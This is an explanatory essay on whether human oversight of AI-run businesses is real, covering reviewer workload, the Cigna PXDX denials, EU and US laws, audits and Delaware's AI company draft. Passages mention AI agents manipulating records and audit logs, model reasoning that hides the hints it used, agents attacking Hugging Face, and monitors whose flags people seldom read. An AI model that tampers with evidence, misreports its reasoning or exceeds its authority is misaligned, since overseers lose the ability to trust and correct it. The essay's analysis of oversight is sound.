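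A human veto looks more useful when its purpose is to stop bad work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human approval makes AI-assisted social science more reliable, based on 280 research runs that three experts judged without knowing which setup had produced them. The study counted a human's refusal to publish a flawed result as a success. The staff who stopped Claudius from signing an illegal onion contract did something similar. They only had to recognize one bad contract, which they could do without being better than the AI system at running the shop.

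*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of this evidence comes from short tests in artificial settings. We can learn little from such tests about how someone handles approvals after giving hundreds of them in a week.

### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, one officer can review 24 decisions. If the AI system makes 2,400 decisions a day, she can review 1% of them, and the company would need 100 reviewers to cover them all. If the law or the company requires her to approve every decision herself, she has 12 seconds for each.

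Cheaper AI makes this worse, because a company can double the number of decisions by paying for more computing but has to hire and train people to double the number of reviews. An AI system can create overload and urgency at the same time, and Aghion and Tirole list both among the things that give subordinates real authority even when the boss keeps every formal power.

A company may also decline to pay for reviewers it could afford. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a draft financial brief takes 27 minutes and missing an error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, since 27 minutes is 4.5% of ten hours. (The paper tested its predictions on AI reviewers, not people.) Once the system's error rate falls to 1%, a company that counts only its own time does better to stop checking these drafts. If each error also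 wastes 90 hours of a customer's time, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.45%, but the company has no reason to count the customer's hours unless the law makes it pay for them.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The US health insurer Cigna shows how a company can keep a human signature on decisions while removing nearly all human review. Many states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims for tests that were not on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

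At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the two months, roughly 3,000 per working day. Cigna set a target of four minutes for a different kind of decision, the advance approval of treatment, according to PNHP, a doctors' group that reposted a later ProPublica article. At that pace, Dopke's denials would have taken one person about four years.

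One of them was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test confirmed a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because none had been documented before the test. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A congressional committee later asked the company about the system.

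PXDX was a fixed list more than ten years old, not a modern AI system. Automation bias does not explain what happened, because the doctors had no file in front of them to misjudge. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each claim by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. The company had saved money by removing the review that the signature was supposed to represent. Any AI-run company required to have a human approve its decisions could do the same, even with a system that was not very capable.

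### A software company that doubled its output

The loss of control can also be gradual and unplanned. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end AI tools had written about 90% of them.

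The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving roughly twice as many without comment.

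The figures imply that people still did more reviewing in total, with about 1.7 times as many changes receiving a written comment as before. But the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, because the total volume tripled and the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell suddenly. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This is decent evidence that automated review was good enough for ordinary faults, but weaker evidence about rare ones, because the measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully.

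Because the error rate is flat, the officer has no reason to hire more reviewers, even though each month fewer people understand the code well enough to replace the AI tools if they go wrong.

Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

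AI developers review much less of their own agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from Anthropic's reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week and that people read about 50 of these. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, so people read about one in a million overall. This may be a sensible use of their time, but what they know about the agents depends almost entirely on what the monitors flag.

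### Laws that ask for more than a signature

European lawmakers and regulators have already tried to distinguish a real decision-maker from a nominal one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply for contracts, consent and specific laws, and usually come with a right to human intervention. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

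The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the article broadly in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a low score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would be clearly responsible, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency had not refused the loan. The test is who determines the result in practice, which is the right test for an AI-run company. Under this test, a lender can no longer avoid the article by having a clerk refuse everyone with a low score.

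In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to dismissals. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers, so the decisions counted as automated. A European insurer that copied Cigna's method would probably lose on the same ground.

The rule is harder to apply when reviewers sometimes reject the AI's advice. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment rejected 45% of the advice, so a court would struggle to say that they drew strongly on it, but their decisions were still discriminatory. Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply when an AI system signs a ruinous supply contract.

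Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another provision requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

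These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July. It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Even then, much of what an AI-run company does will fall outside Article 14, because tasks such as choosing suppliers and setting shop prices are not normally high-risk uses. The article requires overseers to be able to catch errors, but it does not set a minimum share they must catch or a general limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Its most concrete rule covers remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That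 rule is much easier to enforce than a requirement to be aware of a bias.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone depends on the same distinction. If a manager's click is enough to make the decision human, an employer can comply with almost no effort. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, tried to define what the manager had to do. If an employer relied primarily on a system's output to dismiss someone, a human reviewer would also have had to look at other relevant information, such as the personnel file or colleagues' reviews. This is a better test than asking whether a human approved the decision, because an investigator can check whether anyone opened the file, a check that Cigna's doctors would have failed.

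### Green's criticism of oversight mandates

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight most of them call for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave participants a defendant's file with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions.

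Green's second objection, a political one, is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a system that it could not otherwise justify. When the system fails, the front-line reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone," taking the blame for the people who bought it. Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

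The later experiments mostly support Green's claim about ability. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, though the Cigna case fits it well, since a doctor's name on the letter made the denial look like a medical judgment. Neither claim implies that a company should have no human reviewers. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study caught a third of the system's errors, and a reviewer with that record could be valuable where an error is deadly and a false alarm leads only to a phone call. Green's demand for evidence is also compatible with an oversight mandate if the mandate requires results.

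### Thresholds, samples and limits on workload

One way to make oversight realistic is to have officers review fewer decisions. Artzt and deVadoss would require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions that affect jobs, housing, healthcare and other essential interests. If 5% of the company's 2,400 daily decisions were above the threshold, five officers could review all 120 each day and spend 20 minutes on each decision.

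Someone has to choose which decisions the officers review. If the AI system chooses, its errors determine what the officers see. A simple threshold is easier to verify but easier to get around. If officers review only purchases above $10,000, a $12,000 purchase split into three $4,000 orders would avoid review. The rule would have to count related orders together, and a person would occasionally have to check orders below the threshold.

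Randomly sampling an AI system's decisions protects against patterns of error more than against single errors. If the system makes 2,400 decisions a day and 1% are harmful, an officer who reviews 24 at random each day has about a 21% chance of seeing a harmful one on any given day and about a 70% chance over a five-day week. She would probably discover the problem within a fortnight, but by then the system would have made more than 200 harmful decisions. If only one decision in 10,000 is harmful, she would wait more than a year on average to see the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related limit of testing agents before release, which cannot cover every sequence of actions they might take, and therefore recommends that people supervise agents while they are running, at least where mistakes are costly or irreversible.

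A limit on each reviewer's workload addresses Cigna's method directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk, and suggests pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue grows too long. If regulators had capped Cigna's doctors at even 200 denials a day, Dopke could not have signed 3,000. A company would resist such a cap because it ties output to the size of the human staff. The cap also guarantees only that reviewers have enough time, since a bored reviewer can spend 20 minutes on a case and still approve it without thinking.

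The same paper proposes testing reviewers by planting known errors among the decisions sent to them for approval and counting how many they catch. If an officer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her approval is good evidence that a decision is sound, but if she catches only five, the safeguard does not work and a regulator could refuse to accept it. Such a test comes close to providing the evidence that Green wants, and it measures how well reviewers catch errors, which Article 14 leaves unmeasured. Someone outside the company must write the test, since the company could plant errors that anyone would notice.

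Finding an error is useful only if the officer can afford to act on it. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorize an unpredictable agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. But a legal power to revoke may not be enough. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who lets a subordinate start a project and keeps only the right to stop it will do so only if the loss from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping. If nobody at a company can run its warehouse without the AI system, switching the system off means closing the warehouse. An officer who finds a $50,000 problem will leave the system on if a day's closure costs $200,000, unless the company has kept enough people who know how to do the work by hand.

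## Audits, activity logs and disclosure duties

A regulator cannot see from outside a company whether an officer reads what she approves, or whether the business could run for a day with its AI system switched off. Someone independent has to go into the company, examine its records and report. Many companies already pay for financial audits, and AI developers test their models, but neither is meant to find out who controls a company.

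### What an audit would have to establish

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to the storage company in the earlier example, whose software has started locking out customers who have paid. The auditor would need to establish five things:

1. Which system made the decision. "The software" may be several models from different vendors, and the version that ran in March may be gone by June.
2. What instructions it was following, and who last changed them.
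3. Who could have intervened, meaning someone who knew about the lockouts and had both the authority and the time to stop them.
4. Whether that person did intervene. If Ines, the only member, opened an alert at 9:05 and closed it four seconds later, she probably did not read it.
5. Whether the records are complete. A log of 40 lockouts is misleading if there were 90.

Companies tend to use an organizational chart to show oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns firms preparing for EU rules that such a chart does not prove oversight. It recommends showing who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

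| | Financial audit | Model evaluation | Audit of effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are the accounts accurate? | How does the model behave in tests? | Who can understand, change and stop the decisions? |
| Main evidence | Invoices, bank confirmations, stock counts | Results on test tasks | Logs, instructions, access rights, trials of the off switch |
| Storage company | Could pass if it records the rent correctly | Could pass if the fault lies in this company's instructions | Would fail, because Ines has promised never to intervene |

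The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors of larger US public companies to also report on internal controls, which is the closest existing equivalent to an audit of control. But these reports cover controls over financial reporting, and locking out a few dozen paying customers would hardly affect the accounts.

An auditor could also test whether the officer can control the system by asking her, without warning, to stop it. If she needs four hours and the system makes 300 decisions an hour, another 1,200 decisions will take effect before it stops. That figure would be more useful to a regulator than a written assurance that an off switch exists.

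### Whom the current rules cover

Illinois will require "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), the term covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The duty starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

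The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, gives more detail about audits. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". This comes close to a test of who has effective control, and an auditor who took it seriously would check whether the responsible executive has the power in practice to stop what the developer is doing.

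The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, and each later violation carries up to $3 million. The developer may redact the report before publishing it and sending it to the state.

SB 315 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that people at Anthropic read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that automated monitors flag. If the evidence of an incident is in a flagged transcript that nobody has read, a developer could argue that the 72 hours have not started. A court might decide that a company knows what its monitors have flagged, but the bill does not settle the point.

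California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to undergo an audit. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no developer or user of AI has to hire one. Earlier drafts would have given certified developers a defence, or at least a presumption of reasonable care, in lawsuits over harm. The final law makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive. This is a clear improvement, because the drafts would have let a developer buy legal protection from an organization it had chosen itself.

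AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before they sell or conduct such audits. They may not audit their own work, and they must keep supporting documents for ten years. Their reports must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access they were given. The law covers more than frontier models, so it would govern an audit of an AI-run lender if another law required the audit or the lender commissioned it.

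OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three state laws, MLex (2026) reports, and want Congress to set a national standard.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, covers only the companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which a company could ignore without breaking any law. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

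The EU's AI Act has the only rules in this group that apply to many ordinary users of AI. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and let the organization that uses it follow its operation. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control, so a lender whose vendor keeps all the logs may have none to produce.

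The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Nick van Terheyden, the patient in the Cigna case, won his appeal seven months after his test. A European insurer that kept its logs for only that long might have deleted the evidence by then, although the Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose.

The logs may also leave out how people used and supervised the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current logs focus on events such as inputs, outputs and errors, while many serious failures come from confused roles, careless delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a log might show that a manager confirmed a hiring system's rejection three seconds after the system made it, but not whether the manager had opened the application.

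| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly independent audit, published with redactions | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Organizations that seek state designation to assess AI | Criteria for designation, with no duty to hire one | Agency acts by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI controls needed to comply with state law | Registration, independence, signed reports | January 2029 |
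| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Controls, outside auditor and board committee, all voluntary | September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Most of these rules apply to companies that develop AI models, not to businesses that are run by them. Illinois will require a yearly audit of Anthropic, where people still hold the senior jobs, but will not require one of Andon Labs for running a shop on another company's model, even if no human makes any decisions there. A frontier developer that let AI systems run its own operations would be both a model developer and an AI-run business, and the Illinois audit could matter a great deal in that case.

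### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, imposes an audit duty on ordinary businesses that use AI. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it passes 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.70. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum and does not require employers to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

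In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. The city's rules define this narrowly, requiring roughly that the tool's output be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, so one that keeps a recruiter in the process can decide that its tool does not and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

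The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement in a review published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Those cases were not confirmed violations, but the large difference suggests that the department's checks were not thorough.

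An AI-run company could exploit the same weakness more easily. If a law applied only where AI makes "most" decisions, the company could pay someone to click "approve" on each one and then claim to be exempt. A safer rule would require every company above a certain size to report how many decisions its software makes and how many of those a person changes. The regulator would then decide which companies need an audit.

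### The Gujarat experiment

An employer that commissions an audit usually picks and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports a two-year randomized trial with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat.

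Certain polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. For a randomly chosen half of the 473 plants in the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

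Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

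Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with reformed audits, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which may explain why those plants reacted most. Honest reports would probably have achieved much less if nobody had been prepared to act on them.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, but the trial tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

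### Which of these features would transfer to AI audits

Central payment of auditors would transfer most easily. The Illinois act already lets a state agency charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and an agency could collect audit fees similarly. Currently, the developer chooses the auditor and pays them directly. The bans on result-dependent fees in Illinois and California are worthwhile, but even an auditor on a flat fee has a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again next year or want a job with the developer. AB 1405 forbids individuals to seek or accept employment with a company while they are auditing it, but the legislature dropped an earlier clause that would have extended the ban for a year afterwards.

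Random assignment needs a large pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had one because measuring smoke is a fairly standard skill. If only four firms can audit a frontier developer and two of them already work for it, that leaves only two to choose from. The pool could grow faster for ordinary AI-run businesses, where the auditor mainly needs to read logs and test who can stop the system.

Even infrequent rechecks can deter an auditor from reporting false findings. If a regulator rechecks a random 20% of an auditor's findings and ten are false, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%, so the penalty would have to be large. In US accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors' work. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. The board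 deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, but a rate that high in an established profession is discouraging for a new one.

Back-checking an AI decision is harder than measuring a chimney a second time, because the company must have kept the inputs, the instructions and the version of the system that made the decision. The vendor may have withdrawn that version, so a law that relied on back-checks would have to require someone to preserve it.

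### When the audited system produces the evidence

In an AI-run company, the system under audit may write the log, answer the auditor's questions and draft the report to the board. In *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the law firm Fasken notes reports of AI agents manipulating records and audit logs, and asks how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Fasken is discussing Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies, which would require detailed activity logs, but the same problem affects any audit based on such logs.

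Auditors of companies run by people have also had to learn not to rely on records the company supplies. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. According to the Financial Times, its auditor EY had for years relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, and had not checked directly with the bank in Singapore. Auditors ordinarily address this problem by getting evidence from parties the company does not control, such as banks' payment records, suppliers' orders and customers' emails.

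An auditor who picks entries from the log and looks for matching payments can find invented entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, she has to start with records from outside the log. Suppose an AI-run lender must send every applicant a numbered receipt, and has removed 2% of its refusals from the log. If the auditor contacts 150 refused applicants at random and looks up their receipt numbers in the log, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry. She would need to get the applicants' names from a source the lender does not control, such as the credit agencies it consulted.

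A company can also make later changes to its own log detectable. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described the basic method in 1991. A program computes a short code, or fingerprint, from each log entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Every evening the company deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider. If anyone later alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all the ones after it change, so the log no longer matches what the outsider holds. From 1995 the company Surety published such fingerprints in the New York Times, where no customer could secretly replace them.

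The method shows only that nobody has changed the log since the deposit. If the system left out a lockout or described it falsely at the time, the fingerprint will still match. It is therefore better for a separate component to record events before the AI system can edit the information. For example, the payment processor could log payments, and the electronic locks at the storage units could log lockouts. The AI system would need permission to use these tools but not to change their records.

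The obvious candidates to hold an independent copy of a company's activity logs both have drawbacks. A vendor may be liable if the logs reveal a defect in its model, and a state agency would accumulate sensitive data on millions of customers. Giving the agency only cryptographic hashes of the logs avoids most of the privacy problem, but the company must then keep the full logs and hand them over on request. A law could treat a missing log, or one that doesn't match its hash, as evidence against the company, so that destroying the log would not help it.

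Outside records can show that the lender refused a loan, but they seldom show why. Asking the system for its reasons is convenient but not very reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave AI models questions along with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better or worse, but an auditor should not assume that a fluent explanation is accurate.

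Rerunning a decision gives better evidence of what influenced it than the system's stated reasons do. If a lender has preserved the version of the system it used, an auditor can submit the same application 100 times with the applicant's real postcode and 100 times with another one. If the system approves 61 in the first set and 92 in the second, the postcode affected its decisions, whatever its stated reasons. This works for loans and job applications, which have clear inputs, but much less well for a decision that emerged from weeks of messages between several agents.

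### Audits performed by AI

No human team can read all the records of a busy AI-run company, so auditors will also use AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used AI to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

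None of this shows that METR's findings were wrong. An investigator may need a capable model to follow what other capable models did, and few organizations could afford the cost. But the arrangement made METR dependent both financially and technically, and a related model might share the blind spots of the agents it examines. METR was not working under either state's audit law. If it had been, a lawyer could argue about whether free credits are ordinary payment for an audit or a relationship that impairs independence.

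An auditor could reduce the technical risk by using a model from another developer and having people repeat a random sample of the work. She could also test the AI tool with planted faults, as a regulator might test a human reviewer, though a good score is weaker evidence that the tool would catch the kinds of faults nobody thought to plant.

Whoever signs the audit report has to answer for it, and the laws differ on who must sign. The Illinois bill requires the lead auditor to sign and the report to list the personnel involved, so there should be a human to question. AB 1405 requires a statement signed by "the AI auditor", which it defines as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI systems for others. An AI system could not register as an auditor in its own name, but a company run mostly by an AI system might be able to. Other clauses refer to the "individuals" who perform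 the audit and the skills they must have between them. A court would probably read these clauses as requiring some humans to take part, but not to do much of the audit.

If such a firm approved a dangerous company, California could remove the firm from the register and refer the matter to the attorney general, but the owner could then set up another firm with the same software. A licensed accountant has more to lose because, under AB 1405, complaints about accountants go to their licensing board, which can end a career.

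The people harmed may have no claim against the auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor's general duty of care is owed to the client, not to everyone who relies on the report. AB 1405 does not give others a right to sue. An AI-run lender could in principle recover money from a careless auditor, but it has little reason to complain about an audit that was too favourable. The applicants it wrongly refused probably could not recover money from the auditor.

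## Company forms designed for AI management

A legislature can set conditions that a founder must meet before getting limited liability, whereas an auditor can examine a company only once it exists. Delaware and Argentina have drafted company forms for businesses managed by AI systems, and a 2026 law article proposes another, the A-corp. In all of these forms, the company owns the property and answers in court, as in Bayern's zero-member LLC. Unlike with that LLC, the public register would show that software is in charge, so a state could make rules specifically for such companies.

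### Delaware's draft bill

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page Delaware General Assembly draft dated June 2, would create a company form called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It is not law, and on November 30 Fasken described it as waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

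An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary program in which companies try something new under supervision, with some rules relaxed. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the state's chief justice, would normally decide on applications within 30 days. The committee could exempt an applicant from particular Delaware laws and licences if the agency in charge of them agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Each test could run for up to 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after it passed.

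These are the main rules for the company itself:

- An AI agent manages the company. The draft defines an agent as software that makes decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention".
- The company has exactly one member, which chooses the agent.
- The member names a representative, who must be a living human being.
- The public certificate describes the company's purpose in reasonable detail, and the company has no power to act outside it.
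- The agent documents every action it takes in a signed record. An electronic mark counts as a signature.
- The applicant swears that it can shut the agent down when the test ends, or sooner if the state revokes its permission.
- The company may do any lawful business except banking.
- The company dissolves if it has no member, and no operating agreement can change this.

The last rule prohibits the zero-member LLC, and because one AIC cannot be a member of another, two AICs cannot own each other. Fasken also describes encoding limits in the agent that it must check before acting. The June draft contains no such requirement, though the committee could add one by rule.

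The draft also limits whom an AIC may deal with. A company in the sandbox may test its business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, a term that excludes individuals. Under a literal reading, an AIC could rent a storage unit to a restaurant but not to a family. This may be unintended, since another clause sets out how counterparties can report a consumer protection problem. The limit would not protect bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by an AIC's delivery robot, who have not agreed to deal with the company.

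### What the human representative has to do

The draft defines the representative as someone who acts on the member's behalf, but the only specific duties it lists are to be reachable, receive copies of lawsuits and accept the authority of Delaware's courts. No rule requires the representative to understand the agent, read its records or have access to the off switch.

The member holds the important powers. It can read every record, replace the agent, change the agent's training and dissolve the company. The member owes the AIC duties of care and loyalty, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so a claim against a careless member would require the member to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver might be able to bring such a claim while closing the company down.

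The chapter on AICs would let a human be the member. During the sandbox pilot, however, only an entity formed in Delaware can apply, and the applicant has to become the member, so no human would own an AIC directly. The member could be an ordinary LLC whose operating agreement makes a program's decisions binding. The same program could then manage the AIC and decide, on the member's behalf, whether to replace the manager.

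The committee could refuse such an application, and it would see the names and legal history of the applicant's key personnel. But that safeguard might not last if the AIC leaves the sandbox. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said in June that she wants to be able to move it into the state's permanent law if the tests go well, according to Spotlight Delaware.

The shutdown rule is one of the better parts of the draft, because the applicant must submit a plan for stopping the agent and honouring its contracts before the company starts trading. However, nobody has to test the plan. If the company loses its agent, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself until then. A member with no staff could not run the business, so it has a strong reason to leave a faulty agent running.

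### Offences that require knowledge or intent

Fraud, bribery and many other wrongs require proof that someone knew a fact or intended a result. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees knew and intended. If an AI agent does all the work, there may be no employee with the required knowledge or intent, and the company could escape liability that a company run by people would face for the same conduct.

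Suppose an AIC rents refrigerated storage to restaurants and the cooling fails. The agent has the temperature readings but keeps advertising the units as refrigerated, and a restaurant loses $40,000 of food. To win a fraud claim, the restaurant has to show that the company knew the advertisement was false, even though no human had looked at the readings.

Section 81-103 of the draft addresses this with two presumptions. A court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. The restaurant could then rely on the temperature data, and the AIC would have to explain why its agent did not know what the data meant.

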